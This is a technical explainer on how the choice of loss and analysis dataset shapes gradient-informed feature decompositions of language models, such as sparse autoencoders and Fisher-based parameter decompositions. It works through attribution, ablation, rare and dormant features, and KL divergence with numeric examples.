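# How the choice of loss and dataset shapes feature decompositions that use gradients

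## What it means to find features with gradients

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by splitting the network into parts that a person can understand. These parts are called features, and a method for finding them is called a feature decomposition. Some decompositions use only the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Others also use gradients, which measure how quickly an outcome changes when a quantity inside the network changes slightly. These methods favour the features with the largest effect on the outcome. Measuring that effect requires a loss, which is a number that scores the network's output, and a set of inputs on which to compute it. Changing the loss or the inputs can yield different features from the same network.

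### Activations, features and superposition

A language model receives a sentence such as "She poured the tea into the cup" as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and at each token, each layer outputs a vector of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers often use, this vector has 768 entries. The layers multiply and mix the activations using other numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every sentence, while the activations differ from one token to the next.

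The obvious parts to study are neurons, the single units that each supply one activation. They make poor units of explanation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, each a fixed pattern across many neurons, and they treat an activation vector x as a weighted sum of such directions:

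x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is on this token, and b is a constant offset. At the last "the" in the tea sentence, one direction might stand for "someone is serving a hot drink" and another for "a noun comes next". The hypothesis that networks store concepts this way has a good deal of support, though *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists studies that found exceptions to its strong form, the claim that every concept is a direction.

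A vector with 768 entries has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h is read as f₁ on, a negative h as f₂ on, and zero as both off. This reading is wrong only when both are on, because they cancel out. If each is on independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the number is reserved for one feature and the other is ignored. At p = 0.01,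 the error from sharing is one-fiftieth as large.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network represented only the two most important. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, which caused interference, so that one active feature looked like slight activity in others. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still treats superposition as a hypothesis that may prove useful without being fundamentally right.

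### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

Nobody knows a trained network's directions in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder takes an activation vector and computes a value fᵢ for each of many candidate directions, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by the corresponding direction dᵢ and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers often call its entries latents and reserve the word "feature" for what the network uses, because a latent may or may not match a feature. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

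Training adjusts encoder and decoder so as to minimise, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is the sum of latent activations, and λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and fewer or weaker active latents. Without pressure towards sparsity, an autoencoder this wide could copy its input with every latent partly active, which would explain nothing. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each token. The training loss in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still combines reconstruction with sparsity.

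This formula does not depend on what the model does next. An SAE of this kind is an activation-only decomposition, since its training would give the same dictionary if every later layer of the model were different. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE without using each direction's effect on the output, so they could use those effects afterwards as an independent check on the latents. A gradient-informed decomposition loses some of that independence because it uses effects on a loss or on the model's output to find the features.

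### Loss, gradient, attribution and ablation

Language models learn by minimising the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that after "She poured the tea into the", a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.8 and "pot" a probability of 0.2. If the next token is "cup", the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the model had given "cup" a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69.

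Suppose further that the hot-drink latent has activation f = 2 at this point, and that each unit of f adds w = 0.693 to the log-odds of "cup" over "pot". The two words would be equally likely if the latent were at zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to f is then −(1 − 0.8) × 0.693, or about −0.14, so a slight increase in f lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.14 per unit.

The gradient with respect to the weight w is −(1 − 0.8) × 2 = −0.4. In general, the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is the activation entering the weight times the sensitivity of the loss to the output that the weight feeds. An activation is specific to one token of one text, but the model uses the same weight for every text. The weight's gradient on the tea sentence therefore measures its influence only on that sentence, and estimating its influence more generally requires combining gradients over many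 inputs.

For an activation vector x, the gradient ∇L is a vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of x. Its dot product with a direction d gives the rate along that direction. Anthropic's research notes *Circuits Updates* (2024) extend this to a dictionary D, where Dᵀ∇L gives the gradients for all latents at once.

Attribution multiplies a latent's activation by its gradient, here 2 × (−0.14), or about −0.28. This first-order estimate treats the loss as a straight line and predicts that removing the latent would raise the loss by 0.28. Ablation tests the prediction by setting f to zero and running the rest of the model again. The probability of "cup" falls to 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.47. Attribution has the right sign but falls about 40 per cent short, because the loss climbs more steeply as the probability drops. Researchers accept such errors because attribution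 takes less compute. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary SAE trained on GPT-2 small with about 69 latents active on each token. Ablating them one by one takes about 69 further runs per token, while one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients, gives an attribution for all of them.

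Setting a latent to zero is the crudest form of ablation. Mean ablation replaces the latent's value with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the latent's value on some other text, which keeps the altered activation closer to what the later layers normally receive.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an original distribution p and an altered distribution q, it is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Ablating the hot-drink latent changes the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.19. This value doesn't depend on which word came next. If the text had continued with "pot", the KL divergence would still be 0.19, but the ablation would have lowered the next-token loss from 1.61 to 0.69.

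### Why researchers brought in gradients

It makes sense to use these quantities to look for features, and not just to test them, because a feature has two sides. Anthropic researchers described a feature as a "representation" when looking back towards the input and an "action" when looking forward to the output. The hot-drink latent represents something about the tea, and it acts by making "cup" more likely. Reconstruction error measures only how well a dictionary captures the representation.

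A neuron can reliably detect something in the input and still have little effect on the model's loss. Shi and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion.

The size of a change in activations is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random perturbations to activations inside language models and measured the change in next-token loss. A perturbation's length correlated only weakly with that change, which could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the perturbation's direction. The gradient-based estimate generally predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for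 small perturbations. An ordinary SAE's reconstruction loss penalizes two errors of the same length equally, even if one changes the output a thousand times more.

Braun and colleagues found a large component of GPT-2 small's activations that has almost no effect on the output. They resample-ablated the direction along which the activations before layer 10 vary most, at every position after the first. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than ablating any of the other 29 leading directions did. Minimising squared error still pushes an SAE to reproduce this component accurately.

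The most striking example of a small component with a large effect comes from a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues summarise. Its method averages the linearised effect of activations on the likelihood of each vocabulary token, which gives a set of directions that influence the model's output. Combinations of 16 such directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of the vectors that represented concepts. Yet when the experimenters swapped this part of one concept's vector for that of another, the second concept entered the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Some advantage was expected because the method selects directions for their influence on output tokens, but it is surprising that such a small share of the variance was enough. The experiments used proprietary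 models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

Activation-only dictionaries can still be useful for studying behaviour, because the directions that help to reconstruct activations are often ones that later layers use. In a preliminary experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey set the latents of an ordinary SAE to zero or doubled them, and compared the rise in loss with that from other perturbations of similar size. The latents affected the output significantly more than chance would predict.

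The case for using gradients depends on dictionaries being too small to hold every feature. Braun and colleagues concede that if a network used a small, fixed set of features and the dictionary had room for all of them, minimising reconstruction error would find the important ones along with the rest. But large models may hold many more features than any dictionary has entries, so training has to leave some out. Olmo and colleagues argue that minimising reconstruction error tends to leave out features with small activations, however much the output depends on them.

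There are two families of gradient-informed methods. The first learns dictionaries of activations. These methods keep the general form of the SAE, but effects on the output influence which latents it learns. Examples are Anthropic's 2024 proposal for attribution dictionary learning and the gradient SAEs of Olmo and colleagues. The second family decomposes parameters. These methods split the weights into components that add up to the original network, and try to do so in a way that only a few components matter on any one input.

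Both families replace "large" with "important", and importance depends on how one measures it. A toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) isolates the effect of the loss. The network had to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions. All the features were equally frequent and took values in the same range, but each had 0.9 times the weight of the previous one in the loss. The trained network represented the 22 highest-weighted features well and dropped the other ten entirely, all of which had less than a tenth of the first feature's weight. The experiment concerns what a network learns, not what a decomposition recovers from it, but fitting a dictionary with too few entries involves a similar choice of which features to keep.

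Attribution also depends on the data. On the tea sentence, the hot-drink latent has a clear attribution. On a collection of tax forms, where it would never be active, its attribution would be zero on every token, even though the network would be the same. A method that keeps the features that matter is therefore keeping those that matter for a particular loss on a particular dataset.

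## How a dataset and a loss set the weight of a feature

Attribution measures the effect of a feature at a single token. A method that ranks features, or decides which ones to keep, has to combine attributions over many tokens. Suppose it squares each attribution and averages over the analysis dataset, which is the set of inputs on which researchers compute the decomposition. The importance of feature i is then

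Iᵢ = average over all tokens of (fᵢ dᵢ·∇L)²

where the product in brackets is the feature's attribution at each token, its activation fᵢ times the gradient along its direction dᵢ. Gradient-informed methods use this product in different ways, and some never compute the average. The formula is still a reasonable model of how they rank features, and it shows where the dataset and the loss come in.

The loss can come from a later token than the activation. In notes from March 2024, researchers at Anthropic computed the same product for the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They took the activations at "Jordan" but differentiated the model's prediction at the end of the text. The latent with the highest attribution responds to basketball terms such as "layup" and "point guard".

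On a token where the feature is inactive, fᵢ is zero and so is the product. Only the active tokens contribute to the average, which therefore splits into two factors:

Iᵢ = pᵢ × sᵢ

The frequency pᵢ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. The effect sᵢ is the average squared attribution over only those tokens. Both depend on the network and the dataset, but only sᵢ depends on the loss.

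### Why the effects are squared

Without the square, positive and negative attributions cancel out. The hot-drink latent, for example, raises the probability of "cup" from 0.5 to 0.8 at the end of "She poured the tea into the". Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, so that "cup" follows in 80 per cent of such sentences and "pot" in 20 per cent. When "cup" follows, the attribution is −0.28, as before. When "pot" follows, the latent has made the prediction worse, and its attribution is 2 × 0.8 × 0.693, or about +1.11. The average is 0.8 × (−0.28) + 0.2 × 1.11, which is zero apart from rounding, even though the latent matters in every one of these sentences. The average of the squares is 0.31.

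Training generally pushes a feature's average attribution toward zero. If the average were clearly positive or negative, the network could lower its loss by turning the feature down or up a little, and training tends to make such adjustments.

Researchers met the problem earlier in pruning, which removes the least useful parts of a trained network to make it smaller. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defined the importance of a part as the squared change in loss from removing it. They pointed out that removing some neurons lowers the loss, so a method can't assume that every contribution has the same sign. In their experiments on image classifiers, squared estimates agreed better with the measured effects of removal than signed ones did.

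The square also has a more principled justification. In *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) multiplied each part of a network by a switch m, set to 1, and estimated how much the loss would rise if m were set to 0. Their approximation has two terms: the slope of the loss with respect to m, and half the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. The slope averages to zero in a fully trained network, for the reason just given. If the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, the average curvature roughly equals the average squared slope. The slope with respect to m is the activation times the gradient, so without the slope term, the estimated rise in loss is about half of Iᵢ. Theis and colleagues found that including the slope term made their pruning worse.

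In the tea example, the estimated rise in loss is half of 0.31, or about 0.15. Setting the latent to zero raises the loss by 0.47 when "cup" follows and lowers it by 0.92 when "pot" follows, an average rise of 0.19. The estimate is about a fifth too low, but using the signed average would have given an estimate of zero.

The squaring has to come before the averaging. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common pruning score that averages the signed products over the data and then takes the absolute value. In the tea example, this score would again be zero. Similarly, when Molchanov and colleagues summed the signed contributions of a large group of weights before squaring, the result had a very low correlation with the group's true importance.

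Taking absolute values token by token also prevents cancellation. *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* (Sapkota and Bhattarai, 2023) gives one version of its score with absolute values and another with squares. The two can rank features differently because squaring gives large effects extra influence. In the tea example, the sentences that end in "pot" are a fifth of the data but contribute four fifths of the average square and half of the average absolute value. Sapkota and Bhattarai also rescale the gradient at the network's output so that all examples contribute similarly, which limits the influence of inputs that the network predicts badly. Each of these choices somewhat changes what "important" means, even with the same loss and data.

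### Dormant, rare and task-specific features

The two factors make it possible to define several kinds of neglected feature exactly.

A feature is dormant on a dataset if pᵢ = 0. It then has no active tokens to average over, so sᵢ is undefined, and its importance is zero under every loss.

A feature is rare if pᵢ is above zero but below some small cut-off, such as one token in 100,000. The cut-off is a convention, so anyone who calls a feature rare has to state both the cut-off and the dataset. For example, a feature for Welsh place names may be rare in general web text but common in a Welsh newspaper.

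A feature can also have sᵢ = 0 even if it is often active. Later layers may not use it on these inputs, or they may use it for something that the loss doesn't measure. The basketball experiment gives an example of the second case. The researchers differentiated the gap between the model's scores for "basketball" and "golf". They chose two sports so that the gap would exclude features that promote sports in general. Such a feature may well be active at "Jordan" and may help the model predict "basketball", but if it raises both scores equally, its effect on the gap is zero.

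A feature is task-specific if its importance is negligible on general text under the next-token loss, but not on the inputs of a particular task or under a loss that scores that task. Either factor can make the importance negligible. A feature for chess notation has a low pᵢ on general text, and adding chess games to the dataset raises pᵢ. A feature that is active everywhere but affects only the choice between "basketball" and "golf" has negligible importance unless that choice matters for the loss or the selected inputs.

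These definitions concern features of the network, so a dormant feature is different from a "dead" latent in an SAE. A dormant feature is something the network can compute but never does on this dataset, and the dictionary will usually have no entry for it. A dead latent is an unused dictionary entry, which may correspond to nothing in the network. In April 2024 Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it had not been active on any of 10 million samples, and reported that fewer than 1 per cent of its latents were dead at the end of training. A low count of dead latents is not evidence that few features are dormant.

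### A worked example with four features

The following numbers are invented. Feature A is active on a fifth of tokens and has a moderate effect. Feature B is active on one token in twenty, but the loss doesn't depend on it. Feature C, which might respond to chess notation, is active on one token in a million and has a large effect there. Feature D responds only to a phrase that the dataset doesn't contain.

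| Feature | Frequency | Average squared effect when active | Importance | Importance with chess games added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| D | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

On the original data, A is 2,000 times as important as C, even though the squared effect of C on a token where it is active is 100 times that of A. Now suppose the researchers add chess games until C is active on 1 per cent of tokens, without changing the network or the loss. If we assume for simplicity that nothing else changes either, the importance of C rises to 0.01 × 100 = 1, five times that of A. The two features would be equally important if C were active on one token in 500.

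D stays at zero because the chess games don't contain its phrase either. More data can change this only if some of it activates D. B also stays at zero, but it is already active on many tokens, so new data might not help. B may instead need a loss that depends on it. B and D would have the same value in a list of importance scores.

The result for C depends on squaring the effects. If each feature's effect is the same size on every token where it is active, the average absolute effect on those tokens is 1 for A and 10 for C. With the chess games added, C then scores 0.1 and A scores 0.2, so A stays ahead. A researcher could instead rank features by sᵢ alone, which ignores frequency and puts C first on both datasets. But the estimate for C would come from very few tokens in the original data, and D would still have no score. Holding sᵢ fixed is also a simplification, because a feature may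 matter more in a full chess game than in a stray line of notation.

### The same rule for weights

The same two factors appear in a slightly different form in methods that decompose a network's parameters. Suppose a layer turns an input vector a into an output Wa, where W is its weight matrix. The simplest mechanism W can contain is a rank-one matrix u vᵀ. It computes v·a, the amount of the direction v in the input, and writes that amount into the output along the direction u.

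Strengthening the mechanism by a small amount ε changes the layer's output by ε(v·a)u. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the loss changes by ε(u·δ)(v·a). The gradient along the mechanism is therefore

(u·δ)(v·a)

In the tea example, v·a is the latent's activation of 2, and u·δ is −0.2, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds of "cup". Their product is the weight gradient of −0.4 given earlier. On a tax form, the hot-drink latent is inactive, so v·a is zero and the gradient is zero whatever the value of u·δ. If v·a is zero on every token in the dataset, so is the gradient along u vᵀ. The gradient is also zero when v·a is large but u·δ is zero. In that case the mechanism is active but the loss doesn't depend on its output, as with feature B.

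If v·a is zero on every input in the dataset, ablation can't reveal a mechanism that the gradient missed. A gradient is normally only a local estimate, but here the change in output, ε(v·a)u, is zero for every value of ε, however large. Deleting the mechanism or making it a thousand times stronger would therefore not change the network's output on any of these inputs.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) rely on this property in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method looks for directions in the weights that strongly affect the output on some inputs and hardly at all on others, and it assumes that many parts of a network play no role in processing any given input. They also argue that small datasets make the effect stronger. Large networks already have many directions in which the weights can move without raising the loss on the full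 training data, and there should be more on a subset because fewer inputs constrain the weights.

In practice v·a may be small but not exactly zero, because directions overlap in superposition. Chrisman and colleagues trained a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions, then split its weights into five parts, one for each feature. Moving the weights along one part mostly changed the output for inputs on which the matching feature was active, with a small effect on inputs whose features overlapped with that one. Similarly, if the feature a mechanism handles never occurs in the dataset, the mechanism could still pick up small gradients from unrelated features. Those gradients would reflect the overlap and would be of little use for working out what the mechanism does.

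### When an inactive direction still has a gradient

Unlike with weights, the gradient of the loss with respect to activations can have a non-zero component along a feature's direction dᵢ even when the feature is inactive. This component, dᵢ·∇L, is the rate at which the loss would change if someone added a little of dᵢ to the activations. For example, when the hot-drink latent is zero, "cup" and "pot" are equally likely. If "cup" comes next, the gradient along the latent is −(1 − 0.5) × 0.693, or about −0.35, which is steeper than the −0.14 found when the latent was active. The attribution is still 0 × (−0.35) = 0, because it multiplies the gradient by the latent's activation.

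A change to a weight has an effect only if an input sends a signal through that weight, whereas a change to the activations supplies the signal itself and needs only a route to the output. The raw gradient, without the multiplication by fᵢ, may therefore reveal a direction that attribution misses. Some gradient-informed methods lose this information. The gradient SAEs of Olmo and colleagues, for example, choose latents by a score that multiplies the activation by the gradient term, so a latent with zero activation scores zero however large its gradient.

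A threshold later in the model can make a feature's gradient zero. Suppose that only one later neuron uses the feature, and that it outputs the feature's activation minus 1, or zero if the result is negative. When the feature is at 0, a slight increase leaves the neuron off, so the gradient is exactly zero. If some unusual input raised the feature to 3, the neuron would output 2 and could change the model's answer. Olmo and colleagues mention a related limit of their method. Some evidence suggests that language models absorb small disturbances to their activations. If so, the gradient may reveal little about the effect of a larger change.

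Even where no threshold interferes, a non-zero gradient along a direction doesn't show that the direction is a feature. At each token ∇L is a single vector, and in a 768-dimensional space almost any direction has a non-zero dot product with it. Researchers therefore need either a candidate direction or a baseline for comparison. Olmo and colleagues made such a comparison for GPT-2. They measured the gradient along the difference between two activation vectors from real text, on the view that such a difference is a combination of feature directions. From layer 3 onwards, the gradient was significantly higher along these differences than along random directions, so the raw gradient carries some information about which directions the network uses. But the directions they tested all came from text the model had processed, and the result may not extend to directions that no text in the dataset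 produces.

### Whether rare features have to drop out

Although feature C has low importance, an ordinary SAE can still include a rare feature in its dictionary. The SAE's training loss averages the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty over the data. A rare feature contributes to both only when it is active, so its rarity reduces both contributions.

Take a feature with activation f on a share p of tokens, and assume that its direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other. Without a latent for it, each active token has a reconstruction error of f². With a latent set to a value g, the error falls to (f − g)², but the penalty adds λg. The total is lowest at g = f − λ/2, and the saving compared with having no latent is (f − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens, this is

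p × (f − λ/2)²

The frequency multiplies the whole expression, so it can't change whether adding the latent lowers the training loss. With f = 4 and λ = 2, the latent lowers the loss per active token by 9, from 16 to 7. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 1.8 for a feature that is active on 20 per cent of tokens and 0.000009 for one that is active on a millionth of them. The penalty excludes weak features, whether they are common or rare. If f is below λ/2, which is 1 in this example, the best value for the latent is zero.

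The same cancellation applies to the gradient terms that Anthropic proposed in April 2024 for attribution dictionary learning. One term penalizes the size of the latents' attributions, and the other penalizes any attribution that the reconstruction fails to account for. On the tokens where a feature is active, it adds to the first term if it has its own latent and to the second if it doesn't, so p multiplies both contributions.

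The argument assumes that the latent is active only when the feature is. When directions overlap, other features can sometimes activate it too, which puts rare features at a disadvantage, though it doesn't rule them out. The loss from these false activations depends on the tokens where the feature is absent. If a feature is active on one token in a million and its latent activates falsely on one in 10,000, there will be a hundred false activations for every correct one. The encoder can avoid them by raising its threshold, but it will then miss weaker instances of the feature.

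An experiment with artificial data supports this. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. For the least frequent quarter of the features, the F1 score averaged 0.95 over three training runs. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and a perfect score is 1. The SAEs could evidently learn rare features when there were enough latents for every feature. The least frequent quarter was identified from a sample of 500,000 examples, which is too small to rank features much rarer than one in 500,000, so the result doesn't show whether SAEs would learn features that occur once in ten million examples.

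Real dictionaries probably lack room for every feature, though, so features compete for latents, and the size of the saving matters as well as its sign. If only one latent is left, it will go to the feature that saves 1.8 rather than the one that saves 0.000009. Giving credit for effects on the loss changes how features compete, but feature C would still lose to feature A despite its effect on the loss.

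We can only guess how many features SAEs miss. In July 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic noted that an SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that the model, Claude, also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. He supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE. Most features might then be very rare, and those below some frequency might be practically impossible to find without far more efficient methods. This estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. A model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining more common features for its street, trade and name, in which case fewer features would be missing.

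### Too few examples

A feature can also be missing from a decomposition because the data contain too few examples of it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a latent that matched the concept "purple underparts" in bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed a bird with purple underparts. Very few birds in the dataset have them, and the paper attributes the failure to this lack of training signal. The explanation is plausible, though this is a single case.

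*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two features are always active together in the dataset, even if both are common, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For instance, if the ratio of their activations is constant, their sum always points in the same direction, and a single latent can reconstruct the pair perfectly. The network might still use the two features for different purposes on other inputs. Gradients could help separate them if the loss depended on one feature at some tokens and on the other elsewhere.

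In the extreme case, a sample contains no example of the feature at all. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens and the sample consists of n independently drawn tokens, the chance that every one of them misses it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to

exp(−np)

Olmo and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 14 million tokens. A feature active on one token in ten million would be expected to appear np = 1.4 times in that sample, and the chance of it never appearing is exp(−1.4), or about 25 per cent. If a model had a million features of this frequency, roughly 250,000 would be absent from the sample and would have an importance of exactly zero on it, the same as a feature that no text could activate.

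Tokens from real text are not independent, which makes a sample more likely to miss a rare feature. A feature for an obscure chess opening will be active many times in one article and nowhere else. If the feature is active on ten tokens in each text where it appears, the sample has in effect a tenth as many chances to include it. The exponent shrinks from 1.4 to 0.14, and the chance of missing the feature rises to about 87 per cent.

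A feature must appear more than once or twice in the sample for training to fit a direction to it. A feature active on one token in ten million appears 1.4 times on average in 14 million tokens, and feature C from the worked example appears 14 times. The 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would contain the one-in-ten-million feature about 800 times. Whether 800 examples are enough depends on how much the feature overlaps with others and on whether the dictionary has a spare latent.

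## Which loss is differentiated, and what it overlooks

The loss affects a feature's importance through sᵢ, the feature's average squared effect on the loss over the tokens where it is active. Decomposition methods mainly differentiate one of four quantities: the next-token loss, the KL divergence from the model's own output, the divergence from another reference output, or a score for a single task. The same feature on the same input can have a large effect on one of these and a first-order effect of zero on another.

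A constructed example shows how much they can differ. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two possible tokens, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, which corresponds to a difference of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and that a single feature supplies 4 of the 4.6. The feature clearly matters here, because removing it cuts the probability from 0.99 to 0.64.

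| Quantity | Change on removal, estimated from derivatives | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | +0.04 | +0.43 |
| KL divergence from the model's own output | 0 from the gradient, +0.08 from the curvature | +0.39 |
| KL divergence from a reference output that gives the token a probability of 0.3 | −2.76 | −2.37 |
| Logit difference | −4 | −4 |

The first three rows are in nats, the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms.

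### Next-token loss

The gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, a tutorial on curvature by Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), gives this formula. When the model is confident and correct, the two vectors are nearly equal, so the gradient is close to zero.

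In the example, the slope of the loss along the logit difference is −(1 − 0.99), or −0.01. Multiplying this slope by the feature's contribution of 4 gives an attribution of −0.04, which predicts that removing the feature will raise the loss by 0.04. The true rise is 0.43, about eleven times as large, because the slope steepens from −0.01 to −0.36 as the feature's contribution falls from 4 to 0.

This error affects the features behind the model's most reliable predictions, such as the end of a familiar phrase or the second half of a name that has already appeared in the text. Squaring and averaging the attributions helps only if the data include some unexpected tokens. If the other token follows, the slope is 0.99 and the attribution is +3.96, whose square is about 9,800 times the square for the expected token. If the expected token follows 99 times out of 100, as the model predicts, the average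 squared attribution is 0.158, and the single unexpected token accounts for 99 per cent of it. In a dataset where the expected token always follows, the average is only 0.0016, even though the network and the frequency of the feature are the same.

The next-token loss can also miss a feature that shifts probability between tokens that don't occur. Suppose that after "She poured the tea into the", a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5 and "pot" and "mug" 0.25 each. A feature with activation 1 raises the logit of "pot" by 1 and lowers that of "mug" by 1. If "cup" follows, the two contributions to the gradient are +0.25 and −0.25, so the attribution is zero. But removing the feature would raise the probability of "mug" to 0.53, make it the most likely word, and increase the loss by 0.24.

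### KL divergence from the model's own output

First-order attribution would give every feature an effect of zero if the loss were KL divergence from the unaltered model. This divergence is zero when the model is unaltered and can never be negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero in every direction. KL divergence otherwise seems a natural way to measure everything a feature does, because it doesn't depend on which token follows.

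Researchers can get round this by ablating parts of the model and measuring the divergence directly, as some parameter decompositions do during training. The alternative is to use the curvature of the valley. For a small change δ in the parameters,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, usually just called the Fisher. It has a row and a column for each parameter. The same formula applies to a change in activations, with a row and a column for each activation.

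F describes curvature, but computing it requires only first derivatives. For a single parameter, let g(y) be the derivative of the log-probability of token y. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the average of g(y), weighted by the model's probabilities, is zero. Differentiating that average gives the average of g(y)² plus the average second derivative of the log-probability, so these two terms also sum to zero. The curvature of the KL divergence is minus the second term, so it equals the average of g(y)². One can therefore estimate the Fisher by sampling tokens from the model's predictions, computing the gradient of each token's log-probability, and averaging the squares. For several parameters, the square becomes the product of the gradient vector with its transpose.

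In the two-token example, the average square is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.0099. Half of this times 4² gives the estimate of 0.08 in the table, about a fifth of the true divergence. The Fisher therefore reduces the problem of confident predictions but doesn't remove it, because the output distribution is also insensitive to small changes when the model is nearly certain. It does much better for the feature that trades "pot" against "mug", where the estimate is 0.25 and the true divergence is 0.24, whereas the gradient of the next-token loss was zero.

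To compute the Fisher, the tokens have to be drawn from the model's predictions. Averaging squared gradients for the tokens that actually occur gives a different matrix, called the empirical Fisher. In the two-token example, when the expected token follows, the squared slope is 0.01², or 0.0001, which is 1/99 of the Fisher's 0.0099. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that despite its name, the empirical Fisher isn't a sample estimate of the Fisher. The two agree if the real tokens are distributed as the model predicts, which Theis and colleagues assume in their pruning argument. Kunstner and colleagues argue that practical models are unlikely to meet the conditions for close agreement.

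Their evidence comes from optimisation, where the Fisher rescales training steps. On a simple linear regression problem, rescaling with the Fisher worked well, but the empirical Fisher distorted the steps and did worse than ordinary gradient descent. They don't test feature decompositions, but they warn that substituting the empirical Fisher for the Fisher could mislead empirical studies of neural networks. The substitution is also easy to overlook because some papers call the empirical version simply "the Fisher". The empirical Fisher is tempting because it takes less computation. It needs one gradient per example, whereas Dangel and colleagues approximate the Fisher with gradients for several sampled labels.

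KL divergence weights each token by the model's probability for it, so a large relative change in an unlikely output adds little to the total. Suppose a feature raises the probability of "samovar" from one in a million to one in 10,000. Removing the feature makes the word a hundred times less likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0004 nats. KL divergence is also never negative, so a feature that makes predictions worse can count as much as one that improves them.

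### Factoring the Fisher of each input

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, turned the Fisher into a decomposition method. They compute a separate matrix F(x) for each input x and approximate it as

F(x) ≈ w₁(x) h₁h₁ᵀ + w₂(x) h₂h₂ᵀ + …

All inputs share the directions h₁, h₂ and so on, which lie in the network's parameter space. The weight wⱼ(x) is never negative and measures how much direction j matters for input x. An algorithm alternately adjusts the weights and the directions to reduce the squared difference between the two sides.

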